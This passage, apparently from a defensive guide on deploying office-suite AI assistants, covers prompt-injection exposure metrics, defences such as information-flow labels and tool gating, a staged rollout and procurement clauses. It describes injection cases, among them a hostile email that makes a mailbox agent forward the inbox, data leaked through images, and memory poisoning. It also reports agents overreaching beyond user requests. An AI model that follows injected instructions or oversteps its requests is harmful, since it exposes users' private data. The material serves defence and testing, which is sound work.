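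In a test system of about 100 tools, an agent with unrestricted access could see 26 risky tools at every step, for a weighted total of 95. The best filter tested cut the average to 0.18 risky tools per step, and the agent still finished its tasks.

This count is the easiest of the new measures to explain to a manager, and it responds immediately when someone removes a tool. However, it can miss data theft, because tools that only read count as low risk and add nothing to the total. An image in an answer isn't a tool call, so it isn't counted either. An assistant that could read a whole mailbox and leak it through an image might therefore score zero. Iyer and Babu also acknowledge that labels on single tools don't capture dangerous combinations. The count requires the vendor to supply the list of tools available at each step, which may differ from the list in the product's settings, and someone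 to assign the risk labels.

### What each measure needs, and why none is a probability

| Measure | What the customer needs from the vendor | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Damage divided by effort | Source code for a full score, or a feature list with permissions for a rough one | The choice of weights |
| Leak paths | Which inputs can lead to which outputs, including background requests | Counting paths as if all were equally likely |
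| Unsafe Action Rate | Permission to test, and full action logs | The choice of scenarios |
| Privilege-Escalation Distance | A map of processing stages and controls | Treating weak and strong barriers alike |
| Retrieval Risk Score | Every retrieved item and its influence on the answer | An average that hides one hostile item |
| Visible risky tools | The tools available at each step | Read-only tools and risky combinations |

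The chance of a breach depends on how many hostile messages arrive, how often the assistant retrieves one, how often the model follows the instructions in it, and whether a route for sending data out then works. A customer may be able to estimate some of these for its own tenant, and the vendor knows more about others, but neither knows how many attackers will try next year. If a bank and a small joinery firm both used the hypothetical assistant, with its score of 24 and its 15 paths, the bank would probably attract far more attempts.

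Howard and colleagues chose a relative measure partly to avoid assigning probabilities to attacks. The Unsafe Action Rate applies only to the attacks in the test, although as a percentage it looks more like a probability. The OpenClaw measure takes the estimated chances of success for an attacker with specified abilities, multiplies them by impact, and adds up the results. The total is an index of exposure, so a board should not read it as the chance of being hacked.

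For the same reason, an organization should be cautious about using these figures to choose between vendors. Howard and colleagues thought it would be a big mistake to compare a Windows score with a Linux one, because the two systems have different features and likely attackers. Manadhata and colleagues did compare rival products, but those products did the same job and the researchers could read all of their code. A customer comparing Copilot with Gemini would mostly be comparing how much each vendor discloses. A vendor that documents eight exit points could look worse than one that has ten but documents only three.

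The figures are most reliable for tracking one tenant over time. A team can score the assistant on the day it is switched on, keep the weights fixed, and repeat the count whenever the vendor adds a feature or the organization removes one. The score measures what the assistant has added. It doesn't measure the percentage growth of the whole suite's attack surface, because the customer would have to score the rest of the suite too. Howard and colleagues advise reading the count for each kind of feature rather than relying on the total, so the record should keep those counts beside the score: "3 March: vendor added file creation. Exits 3 to 4, score 24 to 27, leak paths 15 to 20, weights unchanged."

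Without much help from the vendor, a customer can also measure how quickly it contains incidents. Dehghantanha's Time-to-Contain is the time from the start of an incident until a person or an automatic control stops it. To measure it, a team can run a harmless test agent in a loop without warning the staff on duty, and record how long they take to switch it off.

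## Reducing the exposure

Measures that reduce an assistant's exposure differ in how much they rely on the model to resist hostile text. A disabled feature can't leak data even if the model follows every instruction it reads, but a written warning works only if the model follows it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* similarly distinguishes deterministic controls from the model's own robustness. The table lists measures from least to most reliant on the model.

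| Measure | Who can apply it | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove features, sites and tools | The buyer, where the vendor provides a switch | Users lose the feature, and answers miss the excluded material |
| Separate reading, private data and sending | The buyer for its own agents, the vendor for the bundled assistant | Tasks that combine all three need an extra step or a person |
| Ask a person to approve actions | The buyer for its own agents, the vendor for the bundled assistant | Interruptions, and no work while nobody is there to answer |
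| Enforce rules outside the model | Mostly the vendor, or a buyer with developers | Blocked tasks and the work of labelling data |
| Train the model or screen its inputs | The vendor | Little, but some attacks still succeed |

### Removing what people don't need

An administrator can withhold the assistant from whole groups. The best groups to exclude are people who rarely use it and people who have both a public inbox and access to sensitive records, such as recruiters who also handle personnel files.

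An organization can keep sensitive sites out of the assistant's search results. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that hides a site from company-wide search and from Copilot without changing who may open its files. That gives site owners time to correct the permissions. Microsoft (2026) announced a stricter version for late July, in which a file no longer appears in Copilot just because the employee used it recently.

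The setting doesn't cover OneDrive, and an employee who has a document open in Word can still ask Copilot to summarize it. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to reach Copilot. Microsoft also warns that overusing the setting makes answers less accurate. A firm that hides only its payroll and legal sites will probably notice little difference, but if it hides half its sites, the assistant may no longer be worth the price.

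According to Directions on Microsoft (2024), an older setting called Restricted SharePoint Search let administrators turn off company-wide search and list up to 100 sites that would still appear. New sites stayed out of search until somebody added them to the list. Microsoft is retiring the setting by 31 January 2027 and offers no migration path. The replacement leaves new sites searchable until somebody hides them, so the firm needs to decide whether to hide a site whenever it creates one.

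According to Asböck, an administrator can set the rule that keeps outside mail away from Copilot to cover only chosen users, such as payroll staff. The rule checks only the sender's domain, so a stranger's text would presumably get through if a colleague forwarded it. Microsoft's notice about the rule, updated on 6 November 2026, now gives a general availability date of June 2027. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) lists related rules, including one that stops Copilot from searching the web. Blocking web search shuts out hostile pages but also current information.

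Agents that employees build are easier to restrict than the bundled assistant, because the maker chooses the agent's tools, while the vendor decides which of the assistant's abilities can be turned off. For example, an agent that answers questions about holiday policy needs to read only one folder. If it can also send mail and nobody uses that ability, the owner should remove it.

### Keeping reading, private data and sending apart

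Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a test much like Willison's three conditions into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

A person or some other reliable check has to supervise any agent that needs all three properties. Property C is broader than Willison's condition about sending data out, since it also covers an agent that alters a record.

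Meta's example is an agent that manages a mailbox. If the agent can read mail from anyone, access the real mailbox, and send mail to anyone without review, a spam message could make it forward the whole inbox to the attacker. Its designer can prevent this by removing any one of these abilities. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, although it would then miss new customers. It could run in a test environment with no access to the real mailbox. It could also be limited to writing to trusted recipients, or a person could check each draft.

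A buyer can apply the rule to its own agents. A support desk could use one agent to sort tickets from the public, with no access to customer records, and another to look up records for staff, with no access to tickets. An employee would relay questions from one to the other. If the sorting agent sent ticket summaries to the lookup agent automatically, the separation would fail, because a summary could still contain an attacker's instructions.

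Memory can undo the separation too. The rule applies within a session, but an assistant with stored memory may read hostile text in one session and private data in the next. CoSnitch, the flaw that planted instructions in Copilot's memory, shows this is a practical concern. Meta also says that the rule doesn't cover an agent's mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in its answers, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

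### Why approval wears out

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent for programmers, approve 97 percent of its permission requests. To find out how carefully people read these requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

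An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. That doesn't easily explain the decline from 17 to 5 percent, though, since the setting was artificial throughout. The classifier also missed 7 percent of synthetic attacks in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

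People may think harder about a whole plan than about single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of its plans, although many of those rejections may be about the quality of the work rather than safety.

Letting users write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided on each action separately. Another group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The group with rules saw fewer prompts but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then often said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions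 that went through, 133 had a person's approval.

This is a reason for organizations to set firm rules centrally. If an administrator bars agents from sharing a payroll folder outside the company, employees never see a prompt about it. The remaining prompts should describe the consequences of approving an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that some products ask only "Allow this action?", which leaves users to guess what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agent incidents. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A useful prompt for an office agent would name the file, the recipient and the message that suggested sending it.

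According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should require a person's approval, and cites the approvals in Copilot Studio as an example. The same document reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. If the agent writes the summary, the reviewer's approval still depends on the model.

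### Enforcing rules outside the model

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes software that labels everything an agent reads. The labels record whether the source is trusted and who may see the content, and hostile text can't change them even if it manipulates the model. Anything the agent produces inherits the strictest labels of its sources. Before each action, a separate program compares the labels with a policy and allows the action, blocks it or asks a person to decide.

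In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his unread mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorized to see the figures yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both messages, its draft may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore stops the agent from replying to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied him in, the agent could reply on its own.

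The main drawback of labels is that they spread. After an agent reads one stranger's email, everything that follows may count as untrusted, and the agent may need approval for ordinary work. *Flowsh* (2026), an experimental command line for agents, completed 88.2 percent of its knowledge tasks when a person could approve requests and 58.8 percent when the system refused them all. *APPA* (2026) looks for a permitted way to continue after a block. It reports utility of 64.2 to 91 percent, with no successful attack in 1,320 guarded test runs.

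CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a forerunner of these designs. It fixes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. Retrieved text can then supply a value, such as a date, but can't add a step. This approach suits predictable tasks better than ones where the next step depends on what an email contains.

#### Hiding risky tools until they are needed

In Iyer and Babu's method, risk-aware causal gating, each tool has a record of what it needs, what it produces, its risk and the authorization it requires. Software outside the model plans the steps from the current state to the user's goal and shows the model only the tools for the next step. It hides a risky tool until a trusted source has supplied the authorization. For example, the tool for sending mail never appears if the user asks for a summary. If the user asks for a reply to Dana about the budget, it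 appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

To choose a route, the software adds a penalty for risk:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to a route's total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The route's score is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk. The operator sets λ, and the software chooses the route with the lowest score. At λ = 2, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software chooses a safe route of four steps, which scores 4. At λ = 0.5, the risky step scores 3 and is chosen, but the software still hides the unauthorized tool, so the task fails. In the tests, this lower setting caused half of the tasks that needed an authorized action to fail, but it did not weaken security.

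Iyer and Babu wrote 182 tasks for their simulated test system. They added a hostile instruction to 80 of the tasks and phrased each instruction three ways, which gave 240 trials. The test agent was a simple program that followed every hostile instruction whose required tool was visible to it.

| Tools the agent could see | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All of them | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request's keywords | 100% |
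| Those it could run at that moment | 75% |
| The next ones on the route, ignoring risk | 25% |
| The next ones on the route, with risk-aware gating (λ = 2) | 0% |

All five methods completed every harmless task. When seven commercial and open models replaced the simple program, the last two methods again gave 25 and 0 percent for every model. Gating used about 17 percent more tokens than the method that ignored risk.

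The zero attack success rate follows almost directly from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the software withholds. When Iyer and Babu let hostile text forge the authorization, attack success rose to 25 percent, which is the share of tasks (20 of 80) that they wrote with a risky shortcut. These results confirm that the mechanism works as intended, but they don't show how much it would help in a real suite. Even with genuine authorization, hostile text could change what the reply to Dana says once the sending tool is visible.

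#### Checking each action's origin and authority

*PACE* decides whether to allow each tool call just before the call runs. It records where the call's values came from and looks for a path from untrusted text or protected data to an unsafe effect. It also checks the call's effects against permissions derived from the user's own request, and text in an email can't widen those permissions. If the user asked the agent to book a meeting, sharing a folder falls outside what the request permits.

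The researchers compared PACE with CaMeL, injection classifiers, tool filters and other defences on eight benchmarks, using three model families. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. The table gives results for AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office-like tasks. Each cell shows the success rate of the most effective group of attacks, followed by the benchmark's score for useful work.

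| | Qwen | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.0% / 62.6 | 99.8% / 75.7 | 100% / 73.8 |
| CaMeL | 0.3% / 35.1 | 28.1% / 60.0 | 36.1% / 57.0 |
| PACE | 0% / 59.7 | 5.1% / 75.3 | 8.1% / 72.1 |

PACE reduced usefulness only slightly here, whereas CaMeL reduced it considerably. On AgentDyn, another benchmark, CaMeL scored between 0 and 3.75 for useful work. The PACE team ran these comparisons, and CaMeL's developers might have configured it better.

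PACE's formal guarantees apply to a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can restore an action that the path check has blocked if the permission check accepts it. A further experiment on 1,167 cases suggests a reason for this exception: the path check alone stopped the AgentDojo attacks but cut useful work from 76.8 to 13.6 percent. The permission check provided most of the security with a much smaller loss of useful work, so a vendor could reasonably build it first.

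In the same experiment, however, the complete system cut useful work on AgentDyn from 66.7 to 33.3 percent, although the loss on the full benchmarks was under three points. One set of attacks still succeeded against GPT 30.8 percent of the time. When an attacker could adapt to the defence, none of 30 attacks succeeded, compared with 21 of 30 without the defence, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 11.4 percent. PACE can also miss protected data that an agent has paraphrased or translated.

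#### What suite vendors have shipped

Microsoft has released a comparable system for developers. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) announced in May that the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, now includes an experimental labelling system called FIDES. Developers have to label each data source themselves. A tool without a label counts as trusted and public, so one forgotten label can leave a hostile source unchecked. In the PACE team's tests on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, agents with FIDES did less useful work and fell for more attacks than agents with no defence. The set-up may explain this, but the result is still a reason to test FIDES before relying on it.

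Microsoft has also built prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command line and for some of the tools that connect agents to the suite's mail and Teams. It does not describe any of this as part of the bundled Microsoft 365 Copilot. In describing its Workspace defences, Google credits further training of Gemini, which is a different kind of measure.

Buyers with an E7 licence have coarser controls. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) describes October features that assess each agent's risk and can block it from making changes, require human intervention or shut it down.

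### A staged rollout for a firm of 2,000

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises setting a checkpoint before expanding an agent's reach. At that point, the organization writes down how the agent could fail or be misused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval. The plan below applies that idea to an invented firm. Its numbers are judgements that another firm could change.

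| Stage | People | Length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 0 | 2 weeks | Sensitive sites hidden and a shutdown rehearsed |
| Pilot | 50 | 4 weeks | Two clean rounds of tests |
| First release | 300 | 3 weeks | A clean round in every new department |
| Second release | 1,000 | 3 weeks | The same |
| Full release | 2,000, minus excluded groups | Ongoing | A retest after each new capability |

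1. **Choose the pilot group.** Take 50 people from several departments, including some who receive a lot of outside mail. Volunteers alone won't do, because they tend to be enthusiasts who forgive odd answers. Leave out payroll and legal staff, and keep agents that can send or share switched off.

2. **Plant marker documents.** Write 20 harmless files, each about an invented project whose name appears nowhere else. Put 15 where the pilot group's assistant should not find them, such as hidden sites and restricted folders, and 5 where it should. Ask about all 20 every week from ordinary accounts. If the 5 don't appear, the search isn't working and silence about the other 15 proves nothing.

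3. **Run harmless injection tests.** Get written authorization from the executive responsible for the suite, and check the vendor's rules on security testing. Use test accounts that hold only invented data. Through each of five entry points, send 40 items containing an instruction with a visible and harmless result, such as adding an agreed word to a summary. For each exit, check separately whether invented data can reach an address the firm controls. OpenAI advises following the path all the way to the affected system, to confirm that the control there limits the outcome.

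4. **Write down the threshold for stopping.** Stop if a hidden marker appears, if test data leaves without the required approval, or if staff can't shut down a test agent within 15 minutes. One failure is enough, because these controls should work every time. The model's resistance needs a different standard, since some harmless instructions will probably work. The firm might stop at more than 10 of 200, or 5 percent. It should fix the number before the pilot, so that nobody can raise it after seeing the results.

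5. **Widen the release by department.** Each department brings its own sites and suppliers, so plant new markers there. Turn on agents that can take actions last, and one task at a time.

6. **Retest when the vendor adds a capability.** If there is a switch, limit the new feature to the test accounts until it passes. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that can only read today but gains the ability to write after an update. Test the entry points and exits that the change affects, and repeat the marker questions. If the feature fails and has no switch, withdraw the assistant from the groups with the most sensitive access.

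Under this plan, half the workforce waits 12 weeks for a tool the firm may already be paying for. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. A firm whose staff already use consumer chatbots heavily might shorten the later stages but should keep the stopping rules.

### The first day after a flaw becomes public

Vendors have often fixed a flaw in a cloud suite before anyone publishes it, as Microsoft had with all three ReLeak flaws. The firm using the suite then has to find out whether anyone exploited the flaw before it was fixed. If the vendor hasn't finished the fix, the firm has to block the attack path first.

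1. **Check whether the flaw applies.** Read the vendor's notice and the researchers' report, and write down the feature, the entry point, the exit and the date of the fix. The inventory should show which groups had the feature and since when. If nobody had it, record that and stop.

2. **Preserve the evidence.** Export the audit logs the same day. Cato published ReLeak on 3 December 2026, when a log with 180 days' retention reached back to 6 June, and every day of delay would have lost another day at the far end. Put a hold on the relevant mailboxes, chat histories and files that the assistant created, and save a copy of the current settings. Ask staff not to delete suspicious messages. Investigators will want to know who started each task, which agent acted, where it sent data and whether the action completed, so that they can tell a blocked attempt from a theft.

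3. **Disable the narrowest thing that breaks the path.** That may be image display, a connector or the processing of outside mail. If no such switch exists, turn the assistant off for the people with the most sensitive access. When an agent is involved, stop it and revoke its credentials as two separate steps. OpenAI explains that ending a task may leave an issued token valid, while revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. If data seems to be leaving at that moment, do this before exporting anything.

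4. **Look for traces of this particular flaw.** For the ReLeak attack through generated files, that would mean searching stored documents for links with unusually long outside addresses. Don't try the published attack on live accounts.

5. **Decide what would allow the feature back on.** Name the person who will make the decision, and require both the vendor's confirmation of the fix and a clean retest of the affected path.

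The team will do this faster if it has practised. OpenAI recommends drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including one for a compromised capability and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

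## What to ask and what to put in the contract

Several ways of reducing exposure depend on something only the vendor can supply, such as a switch, a log or the date of a fix. Organizations normally ask for these before they buy, while the vendor still wants the sale. A bundled assistant can arrive without a separate purchase, so the organization has to find another time to ask.

### Why the usual checks miss a bundled assistant

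Companies normally run supplier checks when someone proposes a new supplier, a new payment or a renewal. Suppose a company approved its suite vendor in 2021, after the vendor completed a questionnaire about mail and file storage and sent a security certificate. Five years later, the vendor adds an assistant to the same licence. This may not trigger a new check, because the supplier is already approved and the invoice may not change. Nobody asked in 2021 whether a stranger's email could redirect a search of the company's files, because the suite had no feature that made the question relevant.

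*Supplier Assurance in the Age of AI* (Lee, 2026) describes the same problem across cloud and managed services. A supplier may build AI into its support or data analysis, so the AI never appears as a separate product to assess.

An organization can fix this by repeating its review whenever a vendor's notice describes a new kind of outside text the assistant will read, a new way for data to leave, a different identity for the assistant to act under, or a new subcontractor. Whoever reads the notices can spot these changes, and most notices will contain none of them.

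Buyers may not get answers to their questions. After a workshop with AI vendors and procurement staff in March 2026, techUK, a trade body for British technology companies, reported that questions about liability, transparency, data ownership and changes in a model's behaviour were going unanswered in vendor conversations every day. Because techUK represents suppliers, the problem is not just one that buyers report.

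### What a certificate covers

Vendors often answer security questions by sending a certificate or an auditor's report. These documents are useful, but each covers less than buyers tend to assume.

| Document | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report, Type 1 | An independent accountant found the vendor's controls suitably designed on a given date | Whether the controls worked in practice |
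| SOC 2 report, Type 2 | The accountant also tested the controls over a period, often six to twelve months, and listed any failures | Services outside the report's scope, and anything launched after the period |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The vendor has a system for managing information-security risks, within a stated scope | Test results for any particular product |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor has a system for managing AI, including risk and impact assessments | Whether a particular assistant resists hostile text |

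A SOC 2 report is long, but the buyer needs only a few pages at first. The system description shows whether the assistant is in scope. Another part lists the controls that the auditor assumed the customer would operate, such as removing access for people who leave. The report also shows whether the auditor tested subcontractors' controls, including those of the company that runs the model.

The period an audit report covers matters as much as its scope. Microsoft turned on OpenAI as a subprocessor for eligible Copilot customers on 24 July 2026. A Type 2 report for the year to 30 June would miss that change, and one for the year to 30 September would cover less than ten weeks of it. Vendors often cover the gap after a report with a "bridge letter", but that is the vendor's own statement, which no auditor has tested.

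An ISO certificate may be a single page, so the buyer should ask for the full scope and, for ISO 27001, the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the vendor has adopted and explains any it has left out. A scope such as "the development and operation of cloud services" may or may not include the assistant, so the vendor should confirm in writing whether it does.

Even a certificate with the right scope may cover only the security of the vendor's own systems, not that of the products it sells. The *Secure by Demand Guide* (2024), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the FBI, distinguishes between the two. Relatively few of the standards that buyers rely on address product security. EchoLeak was a product flaw, so the researchers didn't have to break into Microsoft's network. A vendor could hold every document in the table and still sell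 a product with a similar flaw.

The Salesloft Drift theft, by contrast, began with an intruder in the supplier's own code repository and cloud systems. A SOC 2 audit does examine the access controls meant to keep intruders out, although passing one doesn't guarantee that they will. Certificates are therefore better evidence of how carefully a connector supplier protects stored tokens than of how well an assistant resists a hostile email.

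### Official guidance for buyers

CISA's August 2024 guide isn't specific to AI, but most of its questions apply to AI assistants. It divides the buyer's work into questions before a purchase, requirements in the contract, and continuing checks afterwards. With a bundled assistant, the buyer starts at the third stage and has to go back to the first two.

CISA recommends that cloud vendors keep security logs for at least six months and give customers access to them at no extra charge. Copilot keeps logs for about that long by default, but some flaws stay open longer, so buyers should ask for at least a year of logs.

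The guide also encourages vendors to publish CVE records for flaws in cloud services, though it acknowledges that this is only now becoming common. Without a public record, customers may never learn about a flaw that the vendor fixed on its own servers. For example, Microsoft issued no CVE for the missing Copilot audit entries.

CISA tells buyers to ask which whole classes of flaw, such as SQL injection, the vendor has eliminated. That question needs changing for AI, because a claim to have eliminated prompt injection is a bad answer. A better answer would name the actions and the routes out for data that the vendor's software blocks even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

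The newest joint guidance covers agents. CISA (2026) released it on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The agencies also advise organizations to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task before giving it to an agent. Buyers seldom consider this for a bundled agent because it seems to be free.

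An earlier guide from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which British and US agencies endorsed, covers the supply chain. An AI vendor may get its training data, model, software, infrastructure and hardware from other companies, and each component may bring its own weaknesses. A buyer who asks only where the vendor stores data won't learn about most of that supply chain.

Private buyers can borrow wording from public bodies. According to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the UK helped create a European standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for developers and deployers of AI. The UK government also puts standard security schedules into its contracts. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* offers a template for suppliers to document their systems, along with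 contract clauses that would require them to disclose more.

### Seven questions

The answers below are invented, but anyone who has read vendors' security pages will recognize the weak ones.

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity does the assistant use? | "The signed-in user's, except for these agents, which an administrator can list and block" | "It respects your existing permissions" |
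| Which outside text can it read? | A list for each feature, including mail, invitations, shared files, web pages and stored memory | "Only your organization's data" |
| How could data leave? | A list that includes images, links, created files, code and requests from the vendor's own servers | "Your data stays within our trusted boundary" |
| What do the logs record? | The user, the agent, every item retrieved, every action, and the known gaps | "Full audit logging is available" |
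| How do you test for injection? | Results for this product with its tools switched on, the number of attempts, and a retest for each new model | "We use industry-leading safeguards" |
| How quickly did you fix the last five flaws? | The date of each report and each fix | "We resolve issues promptly" |
| Which subcontractors see our data? | Each company's name and country, what it receives, how long it keeps it, and which contract applies | A link to a general list |

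The weak answers may be true and still leave out a risk. An assistant can respect every employee's permissions while an agent beside it uses the permissions of the person who built it. "Only your organization's data" can also be accurate, because an email from an outsider becomes part of that data when it arrives. The strong answers are specific enough for the buyer to check.

A specific answer can still be wrong, as Microsoft's documentation of Copilot's code sandbox was. Buyers should therefore ask who tested a claim and when, and test at least one answer themselves. Logging is a good choice because a small team can check it in a day or two without attacking anything.

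Security Boulevard's *Securing AI procurement and third party models* (2026), a guide for small businesses, advises buyers to treat an unclear answer as a concern and to check whether security and privacy terms differ between service tiers. That check matters for suites that contain several products with nearly the same name.

The vendor's answers should be in writing, dated, and attached to the contract. Many contracts state that the signed document is the whole agreement, so a salesperson's email may be worth little in a dispute.

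### Eight clauses

A lawyer will have to adapt these clauses to the governing law. The periods are judgements that a buyer can change.

**Notice before new capabilities.** The vendor should give 60 days' notice before the assistant can read a new kind of source, take a new kind of action or send data to a new place. The warnings Microsoft gave in 2026 were too short for customers to run a pilot and fix any problems. The notice should go to a named address as well as the admin console.

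**Off by default.** This clause keeps a new capability off until an administrator turns it on. It should also stop the vendor from broadening a choice the customer has already made, as Microsoft is doing with tenants that allowed Claude only inside the Office applications.

The contract should let the customer turn off the assistant in every application within a set time, such as 24 hours, without disrupting the rest of the suite. Turning it off should stop any agents that are running and cancel their credentials, not just remove the button from the toolbar. The contract should also cover what happens to the assistant's stored memories and the files it has created.

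**Access to logs.** The contract should require the vendor to keep a year of logs and let the customer export them without a more expensive licence. For assistants, the logs should include requests that the vendor's own servers make while processing the customer's files, because one of the ReLeak attacks sent data out through such requests.

**Incident notice.** The contract should require the vendor to report an incident within a fixed period, such as 72 hours after discovering it. The definition of "incident" needs more care than the deadline. An ordinary clause covers unauthorized access to customer data. A vendor could reasonably argue that this excludes the confidential-mail fault of early 2026, because Copilot showed employees only mail they could already open. A buyer should extend the definition to any failure of a security control that the vendor supplies, and require the notice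 to list the dates and affected tenants. Such a clause would also have required Microsoft to tell customers about the missing audit entries.

**Permission to test.** The customer may test the assistant, including with injected instructions, in its own tenant using invented data, and the vendor won't suspend the account for it. CISA's related question is whether the vendor has a published policy authorizing the public to test its products.

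**Subcontractor changes.** The contract should require the vendor to name each new subcontractor, its country, the data it will receive and how long it will keep that data. The customer should be able to refuse a subcontractor without giving up the rest of the suite. If a subcontractor works under different terms, as Anthropic does for certain Claude models that retain data, the affected models should stay off unless the customer accepts those terms.

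**Liability.** Vendors usually cap what they will pay, often at the fees for a set period. Suppose the cap is 12 months' fees and the customer has 2,000 people on Microsoft 365 E7 at the list price:

2,000 × $99 × 12 = $2,376,000

For a firm of 50, the same formula gives $59,400, which might not cover the investigation after a theft. Bundling could also lead to a dispute if the cap depends on the fees for the affected service, because a feature such as Security Copilot within E5 has no price of its own. The clause should base the cap on the fees for the whole suite. It should also specify whether the vendor pays for investigators and for notifying the people affected, since contracts often exclude indirect losses without defining them.

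Mondaq's *Procuring trust*, a legal article on public contracts, adds that buyers should settle who does what when something goes wrong, including when a third party's component is involved. A one-page annex with names and phone numbers is enough for most companies.

### What vendors offer, and who can ask for more

The standard terms that Microsoft and Google publish for handling customer data cover older risks better than new ones. Both vendors promise notice of data breaches and new subprocessors, which large cloud customers have long needed for their own compliance, but the terms give customers much weaker control over new AI features.

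| Clause | What comes as standard | What a buyer can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of new capabilities | Announcements, some with only days of warning from Microsoft | Have someone read them weekly |
| Off by default | Not consistently: the Gemini app is on by default, as are Claude models for most Copilot customers | Set an explicit choice wherever the vendor allows one |
| Off switch | Available for many features but not all | Remove the assistant from the most exposed groups |
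| Logs | 180 days by default for Copilot | Export records every month |
| Incident notice | For breaches of customer data | Follow security researchers and CVE records as well |
| Permission to test | Published rules for outside researchers | Use a test tenant and stay within those rules |
| Subcontractor changes | Notice, with the right to leave if the customer objects | Block the provider in the settings, if possible |
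| Liability | A cap linked to fees | Keep the most damaging data away from the assistant, and check the insurance |

The right to leave is of little use to an organization that has kept its mail and files in one suite for fifteen years, because switching would be expensive, as the vendor knows. *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026) lists staff training, connections to other systems, security administration and data transfer among the costs.

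Most customers will therefore have to accept the standard terms. A small firm that sends its suite vendor eight new clauses will probably get a refusal or no reply. Being a large customer doesn't solve the problem either. Channel Dive, a trade publication, reported in May 2026 that Microsoft had cut its volume discounts for enterprises at about the time it introduced the E7 bundle.

A buyer with little influence should ask for the one or two things that are easiest for the vendor to provide, such as notices sent to a named address or a written answer about scope. A reseller or managed-service provider may agree to more than the vendor would, such as watching the settings and reporting changes within two working days. CISA says its questions can be used with both. Connector suppliers are often much smaller than the suite vendor and may accept most of the eight clauses, so the lawyer's time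 is usually better spent on their contracts.

Buyers can also act together, as Dutch public bodies did when the justice ministry and SURF assessed Copilot for them. No single school or agency could have expected as much attention from Microsoft. Trade associations and groups of hospitals could try the same approach, starting with the contract's definition of an incident, since customers' interests hardly differ there.

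### The British competition case

Regulators have more influence than customers over how a vendor bundles its products. Channel Dive notes that Microsoft separated Teams from its office suite in 2024 after pressure from EU regulators, although the company cited customer convenience. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority is now examining Microsoft's business software more broadly.

The CMA opened the investigation in May 2026 to examine whether bundling, default settings and poor compatibility with other products were limiting customers' choices. On 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status". According to the CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*, only the very largest firms can receive this status, which lets the regulator set rules for their conduct. The proposal covers operating systems for personal computers and servers, office suites,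 security software and relational databases.

Bundled assistants are one of the CMA's concerns. *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the CMA is assessing whether customers can freely choose AI tools, whether rivals can compete with Copilot, and whether bundles of security products limit choice. *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that the CMA wants to make it easier for developers to connect their products to Microsoft's.

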